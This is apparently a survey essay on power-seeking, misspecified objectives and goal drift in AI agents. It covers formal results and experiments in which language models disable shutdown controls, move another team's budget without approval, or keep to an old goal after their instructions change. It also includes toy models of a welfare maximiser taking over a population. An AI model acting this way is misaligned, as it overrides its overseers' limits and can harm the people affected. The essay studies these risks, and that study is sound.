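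As evidence that such training can work, Thorstad describes a conversation with the language model GPT-4o. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and wanted only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It replied that it would not give people tumours because this would cause unnecessary harm. The reply shows that the model could state the objection to the imagined AI's plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent that really had only that goal would do.

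The best reply to Thorstad accepts that a useful means may not be worth using, but adds that the case for using it grows stronger as it becomes more useful. Money from robbing a bank would help with only some of Thorstad's goals, and the robbery would damage others. Near-absolute power would help with all of them, including other people's welfare and the rule of law, so he would have to object to the way he got the power or to having it at all. Tarsney accepts that an agent may have such an aversion. But if nothing is known about an agent's goals, he finds it natural to suppose that it is equally likely to want power for its own sake. He also thinks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

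This reply works only if people know very little about an agent's goals. Thorstad thinks training makes some goals much more likely than others, and Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random. These theorems can't show whether training AI systems reliably produces goals that keep them from taking over.

### A valley with energy to spare

The theorems about random goals are even less informative about an agent whose goal is known. They assume the agent is as likely to want a world where everyone suffers as one where everyone flourishes. A maximiser of total welfare prefers the world where everyone flourishes, so we can work out what it would do in a particular case.

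Suppose 100 people live in a valley that supplies 100 units of energy. They use 80 units and have a total welfare of 1,000. The agent can use energy elsewhere to support new happy lives, and has four options:

- It can leave the valley alone.
- It can buy the 20 spare units with medicine, which raises the valley's welfare to 1,050.
- It can take 60 units by force, which lowers the valley's welfare to 600.
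- It can take all 100 units, so that everyone in the valley dies.

The best option depends on how much welfare the agent can produce from each unit of energy. The table shows the combined total for the valley and the new lives.

| Option | 5 welfare per unit of energy | 13 welfare per unit | 20 welfare per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buy 20 units | 1,150 | 1,310 | 1,450 |
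| Take 60 units | 900 | 1,380 | 1,800 |
| Take all 100 units | 500 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

If each unit produces 5 units of welfare, the agent trades, and the people in the valley are better off than before. It starts to use force when each unit produces more than 11.25. Above 15, it takes everything and the people die, but the agent hasn't undermined its goal.

The agent has to compare force with trade as well as with doing nothing. If each unit of energy produces 10 units of welfare, taking 60 units gives a total of 1,200, which is better than the 1,000 from leaving the valley alone but worse than the 1,250 from trading. An agent that overlooked trade would harm the people and produce less total welfare than it could have.

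The agent also has to consider that the people might fight back. Suppose each unit produces 20 units of welfare, and a failed attempt to take everything would start a war that left total welfare at only 200. The agent would then need about a 70% chance of success to prefer the attempt to trading. The agent could also be wrong about how much welfare it can produce. If it takes everything expecting 20 per unit but gets only 10, the total is 1,000, when trading would have given 1,250. The agent has then undermined its end, and it can't correct the mistake by bringing the people back.

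An agent that cares about people's welfare may also want control over them for their own good. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the people in the valley will wipe themselves out in a war, so their expected welfare is 900 rather than 1,000. The agent could prevent the war by taking charge. It would do so if living under its rule lowered their welfare to 950, but not if it lowered it to 850. It gives weight to their right to govern themselves only where losing it makes their lives worse.

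Bostrom's estimates of computing capacity suggest that energy might be used far more efficiently than any figure in the table. By his numbers, one star could power about 10²⁵ simulated people. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, which would still be enough for several quadrillion. If simulated people can have good lives, their welfare could outweigh the losses of everyone now alive. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a goal that an agent can achieve to a degree that outweighs the loss of human control. He doubts that training would produce agents with such goals, but a maximiser of total welfare could have one even if nothing went wrong in its training.

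The agent might not need to kill anyone to make these gains. If it could move people into computers, all eight billion would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. But if moving people took more energy than creating equally happy new ones, and letting them die had no other bad effects, the agent would let them die and create new people instead.

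## Formal results on incomplete, uncertain and limited objectives

The agent in the valley had a clear objective that counted everyone's welfare. But designers could easily leave out something people value, and philosophers disagree about how to rank populations even when they know how well off everyone is. Some researchers have therefore proposed agents that are unsure of their objectives, or that settle for less than the maximum.

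### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose 100 workers in a town either grow food or fetch clean water, and the town's total welfare is

20 − 100/*f* − 100/*w*

Here *f* is the number of workers growing food and *w* is the number fetching water. Food is scarce, so the council has a robot reassign the workers and gives it a single objective, to produce as much food as possible.

| Workers growing food | Workers fetching water | Total welfare |
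|---|---|---|
| 20 (at the start) | 80 | 13.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 16 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.75 |
| 95 | 5 | −1 |
| 99 | 1 | −81 |

The robot helps the town until the workers are evenly split. After that, the town loses more in water than it gains in food with each worker the robot moves, but the robot carries on because water isn't part of its objective.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of those features. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources for something in its objective.

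That result may still be acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. This is true of the town, where no amount of food makes up for having almost no water. It would not be true if welfare were 2*f* + *w*, because moving everyone to food would then raise welfare from 120 to 200. Second, some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. If a law kept at least 30 workers on water, the robot would stop there and welfare would be 15.2, higher than at the start. With a minimum of 10, welfare would be 8.9.

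Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they choose, the overall value eventually falls below its starting level.

The robot in the town achieves its own objective but undermines the council's. An agent that maximises total welfare could likewise undermine what its designers value if they also value freedom for its own sake, because it would protect freedom only as far as freedom made people better off.

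The council could avoid the loss by switching the robot off once the workers are evenly split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this remedy by having designers regularly rewrite the objective to include whatever would benefit most from a little more of the town's resources. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A wasteful robot might immediately destroy most of the water for a tiny gain in food, so the only safe choice would be never to start it. Designers could also require the robot to leave every omitted feature as it found it, though this is hard to enforce for features nobody has listed. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the robot has to let people rewrite its objective, and a maximiser usually has reason to resist that.

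### A small reward for the means

Designers can also put too much into an objective. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An AI assistant that can't tell which may keep cooking vegetables when Alice would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how harmful it can be to confuse means with ends. Their agent moves between a common state, a means state and an end state. It gets nothing in the common state, loses 1 unit for each step it spends in the means state, and gains a large reward when it reaches the end state. It then returns to the common state.

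Suppose the end is worth 100 units, each step at the means loses 1 unit, and the agent has a 1% chance at each step of getting from the common state to the means. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 units, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly give the agent 1 unit for each step at the means. By this mistaken objective, a full round earns 101 units, or about 0.99 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, losing 1 unit per step by the correct objective, which is the worst possible result.

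Designers can make this mistake unintentionally. In a common training method, people choose between short stretches of behaviour, and a program infers what they value by assuming they care only about what happens within each stretch. But people also consider what will come next. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each stretch is a single step, the program learns how promising a state is rather than how good it is in itself.

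In the doubling fund, this agent would be the one that comes to want the money itself. The fund shares the two properties that make the example go wrong. An agent can hold money for as long as it likes, and it needs a long time to build up more after spending it. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and a small reward for the means would do little harm where an agent could often reach the end they serve.

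### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's values an objective needs before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, as total welfare does. In a simple case where every outcome is either acceptable or not, the number of bits is at least

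(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*a*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *a*))]

Here *a* is the proportion of outcomes that are acceptable, *v* is how often the agent must bring about an acceptable one, and *p* is the chance that the agent can reach any particular outcome. The number is large when *p* is small because designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to score a great many outcomes correctly.

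Suppose one outcome in a million is acceptable, the agent must succeed at least half the time, and it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to reach any given outcome. The term in brackets is then about 9 bits, so the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. For an agent that writes and runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest the objective would need millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply. Whether a safe objective is feasible therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

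The proof also assumes that learning whether one outcome is acceptable reveals nothing about any other. But people who know that one poisoned river is bad can infer that the next one is too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

An untrained agent is safe in this model because it can't do much, just as a robot that moves at random falls over. A superintelligent robot with a random objective is more dangerous because it might rearrange the world.

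### Six implications, at least one of which is true

Even designers with unlimited time would face a problem if their own values conflicted. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that they do conflict when people rank populations of different sizes. Any complete ranking based on welfare has at least one of these implications:

- **Repugnant:** for any population of very happy people, a much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better.
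- **Sadistic:** it can be better to add a few people who suffer terribly than to add many people with good lives.
- **Very anti-egalitarian:** for any population of equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with less welfare and more inequality.
- **Anti-dominance:** one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.
- **Anti-addition:** it can be bad to add a group of people, and yet adding a larger group who are worse off can be better than adding the first group.
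- **Extreme priority:** no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's life going from barely worth living to slightly worse than nothing.

Total welfare has the first implication and avoids the others. Ten billion people with 100 units each have a total of 1 trillion, and 2 trillion people with 1 unit each have twice that.

Compromises between total and average welfare have other problems. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a ranking that behaves like total welfare for small populations and like average welfare for large ones. Arrhenius applies one version to a single person with 100 units of welfare. Adding two people with 1 unit each gives a score of about 92, but adding one person with −1 gives about 94, so adding the unhappy person ranks higher.

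In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proved a similar result from weaker conditions. Some critics reject the theorems' assumption about how welfare adds up. If no number of slight pleasures could equal one great good, a ranking could meet all the conditions.

An agent that maximises total welfare can accept the repugnant implication and still have a consistent objective. The theorem gives people a reason to doubt that they want the total maximised, but it does not show that the agent undermines its own goal.

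### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley (2019) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to share out doctors' time, should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. He argued that they should sometimes be uncertain which of two outcomes is better.

A simple version of Parfit's *mere addition paradox* shows what he had in mind. Compare three populations:

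| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people with 100 units each | 1,000 |
| B | 10 people with 101 units each and 990 with 1 unit each | 2,000 |
| C | 1,000 people with 3 units each | 3,000 |

Three plausible principles imply a circular ranking of populations A, B and C. B is better than A because the original people gain and the new people have lives worth living. C is better than B because it has the same number of people, more welfare and perfect equality. A is better than C because a few wonderful lives are better than many that are barely worth living.

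An agent could decline to compare some of these populations, but declining to compare one pair isn't enough. If the agent is sure that B is better than A and that C is better than B, it must also be sure that C is better than A. Eckersley proved that the agent must be unsure about at least two of the comparisons in any such circle.

The agent could also give each principle a probability of being wrong. Let *x* be the highest such probability that the designers will accept for any one principle. The probability that at least one of the first two principles is wrong is then at most 2*x*, so they are both right with a probability of at least 1 − 2*x*. Whenever they are both right, C is better than A and the third principle is wrong. Therefore

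1 − 2*x* ≤ *x*, which means *x* ≥ 1/3

With a circle of *n* principles, the same reasoning gives 1 − (*n* − 1)*x* ≤ *x*, so *x* is at least 1/*n*, and designers cannot push the highest of the probabilities below that. The chance that some principle is wrong is always 100%, and uncertainty only changes how that chance is spread across the principles. A maximiser of total welfare assigns all of it to the third principle.

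The agent still has to act. If it gives each principle a one-third chance of being wrong, it thinks B is probably better than A, C probably better than B, and A probably better than C. If it always switched to the option that was more likely to be better, it would keep moving from A to B to C and back to A, and anyone who charged a small fee for each switch could exploit it. Eckersley suggests that an agent could act only when one option is more likely to be best by some margin and otherwise ask for supervision, or that it could choose at random among options that are reasonably likely to be best. He acknowledges that doing nothing, asking and choosing at random all have drawbacks.

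### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley thought that moral certainty makes agents dangerous, and offered two conjectures:

- Powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if they have certain, open-ended objectives by which more is always better.
- Powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

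He proved neither claim. He supported the first by arguing that other people are likely to get in the way of almost any very specific objective. He also pointed to totalitarian movements, which have often claimed to be certain of what is right.

The first conjecture seems too strong, because a certain objective can give weight to other people's power. When each unit of energy from the valley produced 20 units of welfare, the maximiser took everything, for a total of 2,000, instead of trading for 1,450. Suppose its objective also adds 6 points for each of the valley's 100 original inhabitants who still governs their own life. Trading now scores 2,050, so the agent trades, although its objective is as certain and open-ended as before. But a large enough gain in welfare would outweigh this protection. If each unit of energy produced 30 units of welfare, taking everything would score 3,000 and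 trading only 2,250.

Eckersley exempts objectives that designers have finely tuned to preserve all other agents, though he was unsure whether anyone could define such tuning. If the 6 points count as fine tuning, the example doesn't refute his conjecture, but the conjecture covers fewer agents. Thorstad would also ask for evidence that agents would go as far as disempowering everyone else. Tarsney leaves it to future research to determine when agents that seek power will also seek to disempower others.

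The second conjecture has a different weakness. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it should maximise happiness or knowledge. The valley's energy would help with either, so it can take the energy now and decide later how to use it. People who control the energy, or who can switch the agent off, may also fall under Eckersley's exception for threats to a wide range of objectives. If the agent learns its objective by asking people questions, it has a reason to keep them alive and able to answer. It has less reason to leave them in charge, and its reason to ask them weakens as it learns more.

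What an agent does can depend heavily on how it handles its uncertainty. Suppose it is 99% confident in a theory by which taking over would be 100 units worse than not doing so, and 1% confident in a theory by which it would be a million units better. The probability-weighted average is a gain of 9,901 units, so an agent that maximises this average takes over, even though it thinks this is almost certainly wrong. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines this problem using a firefighting robot whose choice depends on whichever theory assigns the largest numbers. It considers other rules, such as ranking options by their median score or discarding extreme scores. The agent in the example would not take over if it used the median.

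The conjecture is more plausible for an agent that is unsure whether taking power is itself wrong and that doesn't let a small chance of an enormous gain settle the question.

### Recounting a million paperclips

Designers could give an agent a goal it can finish instead of making it uncertain. Bostrom considered an AI that wants exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly or that its memories are accurate. If it cares about nothing else, even a tiny increase in the chance of success justifies using any amount of resources, so it may keep building equipment to check again.

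Suppose the first count leaves a 1% chance of an error, and each recount divides that chance by ten. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Every recount then raises the expected score, so the agent never stops.

Eckersley thought this failure was probably easy to avoid. Designers could have the agent round its estimated chance of success. If it rounds to six decimal places, the estimate becomes 1 after five recounts, and the agent has no reason to do a sixth. They could also subtract a small amount from the agent's score for each action or for the resources it uses. If each recount subtracts 0.00001, the agent stops after three, because a fourth would add only 0.000009 to its chance of success.

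A deadline helps too. An agent that must make a million paperclips by midnight gains nothing from recounting them in the morning.

These remedies stop an agent from using ever more resources for tiny improvements, but not from taking drastic action for a large one. If people had a 5% chance of interrupting the work before midnight, preventing them would raise the expected score by up to 0.05, far more than a recount does. The penalty for using resources would have to outweigh that gain, so designers need some idea of what the agent might do to other people.

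### Choosing among the better options

A satisficing agent accepts any result that is good enough, but it can still wait forever in the waiting puzzles. It might also decide that building a maximiser is a good enough way to meet its target. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the *quantiliser*, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed as a more precise alternative.

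A quantiliser starts with a set of possible actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and chooses one at random from the top portion, for example the top 10%, in proportion to the original probabilities. A strange action that hardly anyone would take is therefore unlikely to be chosen, even if it has the highest score.

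*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of why this can help. A system produces one of three answers to a question, and a flawed program scores them.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scores are a useful guide to the two common answers, but the highest score goes to the rare answer, which is the worst. A maximiser always gives that one. A quantiliser would do better:

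| How the agent chooses | Chance of answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| As the system originally did | 2% | 0.74 |
| From the top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| From the top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Choosing from the top 10% makes any action at most 10 times as likely as it was originally. This gives Taylor's guarantee that the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the original behaviour, whatever harms the scores leave out. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

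Marklund and colleagues' paper on catastrophe shows more generally that, even if designers can convey very little about what people value, in most cases an agent that optimises some objective to a limited degree will do better than one that knows nothing. How far it should optimise depends on the errors in the objective's scores. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising hard stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation stops helping and can then do harm, because the highest scores come mostly from errors.

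### Where quantilisers fail

The guarantee depends on how safe the original behaviour is. If people often do serious damage, 10 times that damage may be intolerable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy set of probabilities would come from. It also warns that designers may be tempted to narrow the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% or less, since performance would seem to improve until the agent suddenly failed.

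According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilization gives the strongest guarantee if the scores leave out only harms, and if those harms are small on average when people act as they normally do. If the harm from every action has a known limit, an agent may do better by maximising the score. If the scores leave out benefits as well as harms, and either could be unlimited, only copying people's normal behaviour comes with a guarantee. For example, suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. Copying people gives an average of zero, but if the harmful actions have the higher scores, choosing from the top-scoring 50% gives −1,000.

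Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, each between two actions that people take equally often. One sequence of actions would cause a disaster, and people would follow it about once in a million times. If that sequence consists of the higher-scoring action each time, an agent that chooses from the top 50% at every step will always follow it. The agent could instead choose from the top 50% of whole sequences, which would at most double the risk, but it would have to rank over a million of them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient way to apply the idea to a series of decisions, assuming the hidden costs of separate decisions don't depend on one another.

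A quantiliser may replace itself with a maximiser. MIRI points out that if people would rarely hand a decision over to a maximiser, a quantiliser will rarely do so either. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilisers too. A successor that maximises would look like an improvement when judged by expected score.

An agent that chooses less than the best option may still seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends Turner and colleagues' theorems to quantilisers and several other kinds of agent. Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged rewards also applies to these results, because a quantiliser's actions depend on the objective and original behaviour it actually has.

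A quantiliser could avoid the endless wait in Landesman's charitable trust. Suppose founders are equally likely to pick any closing date in the next 100 years, and a later date always helps more people. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% closes the trust between years 91 and 100. This helps fewer people than waiting longer would, but it does help them, because the founders never choose to wait forever. The quantiliser has to choose the date once and keep to it. If it chose again each year from the next 100 years, it would always pick a date more than 90 years away, and the trust would never close.

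## Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested some of these worries on language models, the systems behind chatbots. In most experiments, they write an objective into a *prompt*, the text a model reads before it responds, and let the model act in a simulation. Such an objective isn't fixed, because the model may lose track of it, misread it or follow a later instruction instead. An experiment can therefore show that a model put a means ahead of its end without showing that it was maximising anything.

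### Keeping quantities in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models would turn a limited goal into an unlimited one. They gave two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, four simple tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps each. When a model had to keep a single quantity near a target, it usually succeeded.

Both models did worse with two quantities. At each step, the model chose how much of resources A and B to consume. Each had a target level of 100, random changes moved the levels by a few units, and the model lost reward if a level was too far from its target. In one run, GPT-4o-mini consumed 15 units of B at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It kept increasing its consumption, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in a single step and B was almost 11,000 units above its target.

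The model was reducing its own reward, even though its behaviour looks like that of a runaway maximiser. An agent that cared only about reward would have stopped consuming B. The steady increases of five suggest that the model was continuing the pattern of numbers in its earlier answers, which is one of several explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer. Another is that training may leave models with a habit of treating more as better. The model hadn't completely lost track of the task, since when A fell 6 below its target at step 99, it consumed exactly 6 units of A at the next step.

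In another task, the model could harvest 10 units per step, divided between two resources, A and B. Each additional unit of a resource earned less reward than the one before, so the model did best by collecting similar amounts of both. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but harvested only A from step 11, finishing with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If the reward were the sum of the square roots of the two totals, this run would score about 45, compared with 50 for an equal split. Adding a sentence that recommended balance improved the results, but some runs still went wrong.

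The remaining task was more like the doubling fund. The model harvested potatoes, and the more it left in the ground, the more grew back, up to a limit. In one run, GPT-4o-mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation until the end. The stock returned to 20 by the next step even after a harvest of 4, so the model could have taken 4 every time, a third more than it did, without reducing later harvests. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake and took so many that fewer grew back. Since the two models erred in opposite directions under the same instructions, the experiment does not show a general tendency to hoard.

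Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples of failures without overall failure rates, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how common they are. Both models are now old, so the results also don't show whether current models still fail in these ways.

### Returning from a means to an end

An agent may also keep pursuing a means after it has served its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models manage an imaginary firm's investments. In the main version, the model's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to maximise profit first, until the firm's assets passed a certain value. It then had to notice that this had happened, sell its high-emission shares and buy low-emission ones.

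The test has the same structure as the three-period fund. Arike and colleagues tested four models, with 20 random variations of each set-up. The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, and the researchers then watched the model for another 10 quarters. They compared each run with one in which the model pursued low emissions from the start. If the model put 80% of its available money into low-emission shares in the comparison run and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2.

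Three of the four models drifted substantially, and more so after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after as few as 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old ones. The other models were also worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the original instructions were too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single word or symbol, and the models mostly drifted much less. In another test, they replaced the models' replies during the profit phase with meaningless sentences. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that the models were copying their earlier behaviour. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations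 were not statistically significant.

Arike and colleagues also asked the models to state their goals at the end of the runs in which messages from investors and others had pressed them to pursue profit. In most of its runs, GPT-4o mini gave a goal close to profit. Arike and colleagues treat such drift as a possible early sign of *intrinsification*, in which a system adopts a means as a lasting end. But a model that copies its earlier actions might also describe its goal by looking back at them, so its answer doesn't show that it had come to value profit. GPT-4o mini had the correct goal in its instructions throughout, unlike the agent in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, which stayed at the means because its objective mistakenly rewarded the means.

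Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They swapped the two goals, so the models had to reduce emissions first and then return to pursuing profit. The models consistently identified when to switch, and most then drifted only a little.

The models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already failed to switch back. In the longer version of this test, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the profit goal within 10 quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old shares. An agent with the doubling fund would behave similarly if it spent all its new income on welfare and never touched its savings.

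Some of this may have been misunderstanding. In a related test, GPT-5-mini often failed when its instructions didn't say that it had to use the money tied up in existing shares, but succeeded when they said so. Menon and colleagues ran each set-up only 10 times, and the models they tested are no longer the latest. They also ran a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered from the weaker model's mistakes.

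"Drift" can cover several kinds of failure. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two of them. In one, the goal is missing from the text the agent is working with. In the other, the agent still has the goal but loses track of which object it concerns. A portfolio manager might forget that it should reduce emissions, or remember this but confuse which companies emit the most, without coming to want profit for its own sake in either case.

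In one test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the original instructions after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions without sending the model a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had ignored the change, which might suggest goal preservation, or failed to notice it. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched, which makes a failure to notice more likely.

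### Shortcuts that help with a task

A model might also take steps towards a goal that nobody asked it to take, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring extra resources. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a test for this with 76 written scenarios. A second model judges whether each response shows behaviour such as deception, hacking or evading shutdown.

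He and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, makes such responses more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the test on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for solving problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems.

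| Point in training | Responses judged to show instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 25% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| Step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36% after learning from examples to 22% in the final version. These results don't refute the instrumental convergence thesis because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, a model gains little from power or survival when its reward depends only on solving a mathematics problem.

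The test also measures what a model writes rather than what it would do. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The prompt asks it to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model may count as deceptive just for answering the question. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at step 200, where the rate was highest. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of each response, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, some may have run out of space before describing a plan.

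In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) observed how ten language models acted on seven simulated office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running or submitting an analysis before a machine shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling the shutdown controls. The researchers changed one or two conditions at a time and ran every combination of model, task and condition three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, about 5%.

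| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This is the best evidence that they chose it as a means of doing the task. A model that took shortcuts out of confusion, or because it liked having more resources, should have taken it about equally often in both conditions.

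When the rules forbade a shortcut, the models rarely took it just because it was useful. Even when the official procedure could not work, they took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, though some may have lacked the skill. In one task, the model had to prevent a service from slowing down but was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team's account without the required approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

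Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. A model that took the shortcut 1% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of never taking it in 168 runs. In a follow-up with blocked procedures, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem instead.

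Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. In most cases, a model tried the official procedure first and then used the shortcut to complete the task. The models broke rules to achieve their ends but did not accumulate means at the expense of those ends.

### A lake shared by five agents

In the experiments so far, each model acted alone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied groups that could destroy a resource they all depended on. In one simulation, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month, each agent decides how much to catch, and then the agents talk to one another. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good.

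If the agents catch 10 tons each, 50 tons remain and the lake is full again a month later, so each agent can catch 120 tons over the 12-month simulation. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and two similar problems, with five runs of each. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs and gathered an average of 66 units per agent. Several smaller models always destroyed the resource in the first month.

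The agents might have failed because they were selfish or because they misjudged the consequences. Each was rewarded for its own catch, so they faced something like the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Piatti and colleagues think most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of overfishing. When they added a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived much longer. An agent that wanted to grab as much as possible before the others did would have had little reason to respond to the warning.

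The researchers also added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The share of groups that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total per agent fell from 66 to 35. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per set-up. Large models could sustain the fishery with or without the warning, while smaller ones failed without it. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to fish less. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites another experiment in which agents looked after a shared resource better when they explicitly considered future consequences. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning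 didn't reliably lead to cooperation and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a later version of the fishery to test whether agents would sacrifice some members to save the rest. The agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, fishing alone can't support all five agents. They readily proposed rules that would remove members and save the group, but almost always voted these rules down.

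Suppose all five agents will die if they stay together, but four can survive if one leaves. A maximiser of total welfare would vote to remove one, unless the removal did enough harm elsewhere. The agents in the experiment mostly refused and voiced ethical concerns. Researchers could make them more or less willing to accept a sacrifice, so their reluctance may depend heavily on their instructions.

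### Training towards a proxy

In the experiments with prompts, a model may fail because it doesn't pursue its goal consistently. Training can produce the opposite problem, where a model keeps getting better at pursuing a goal that is only a proxy for the intended one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measures how this happens.

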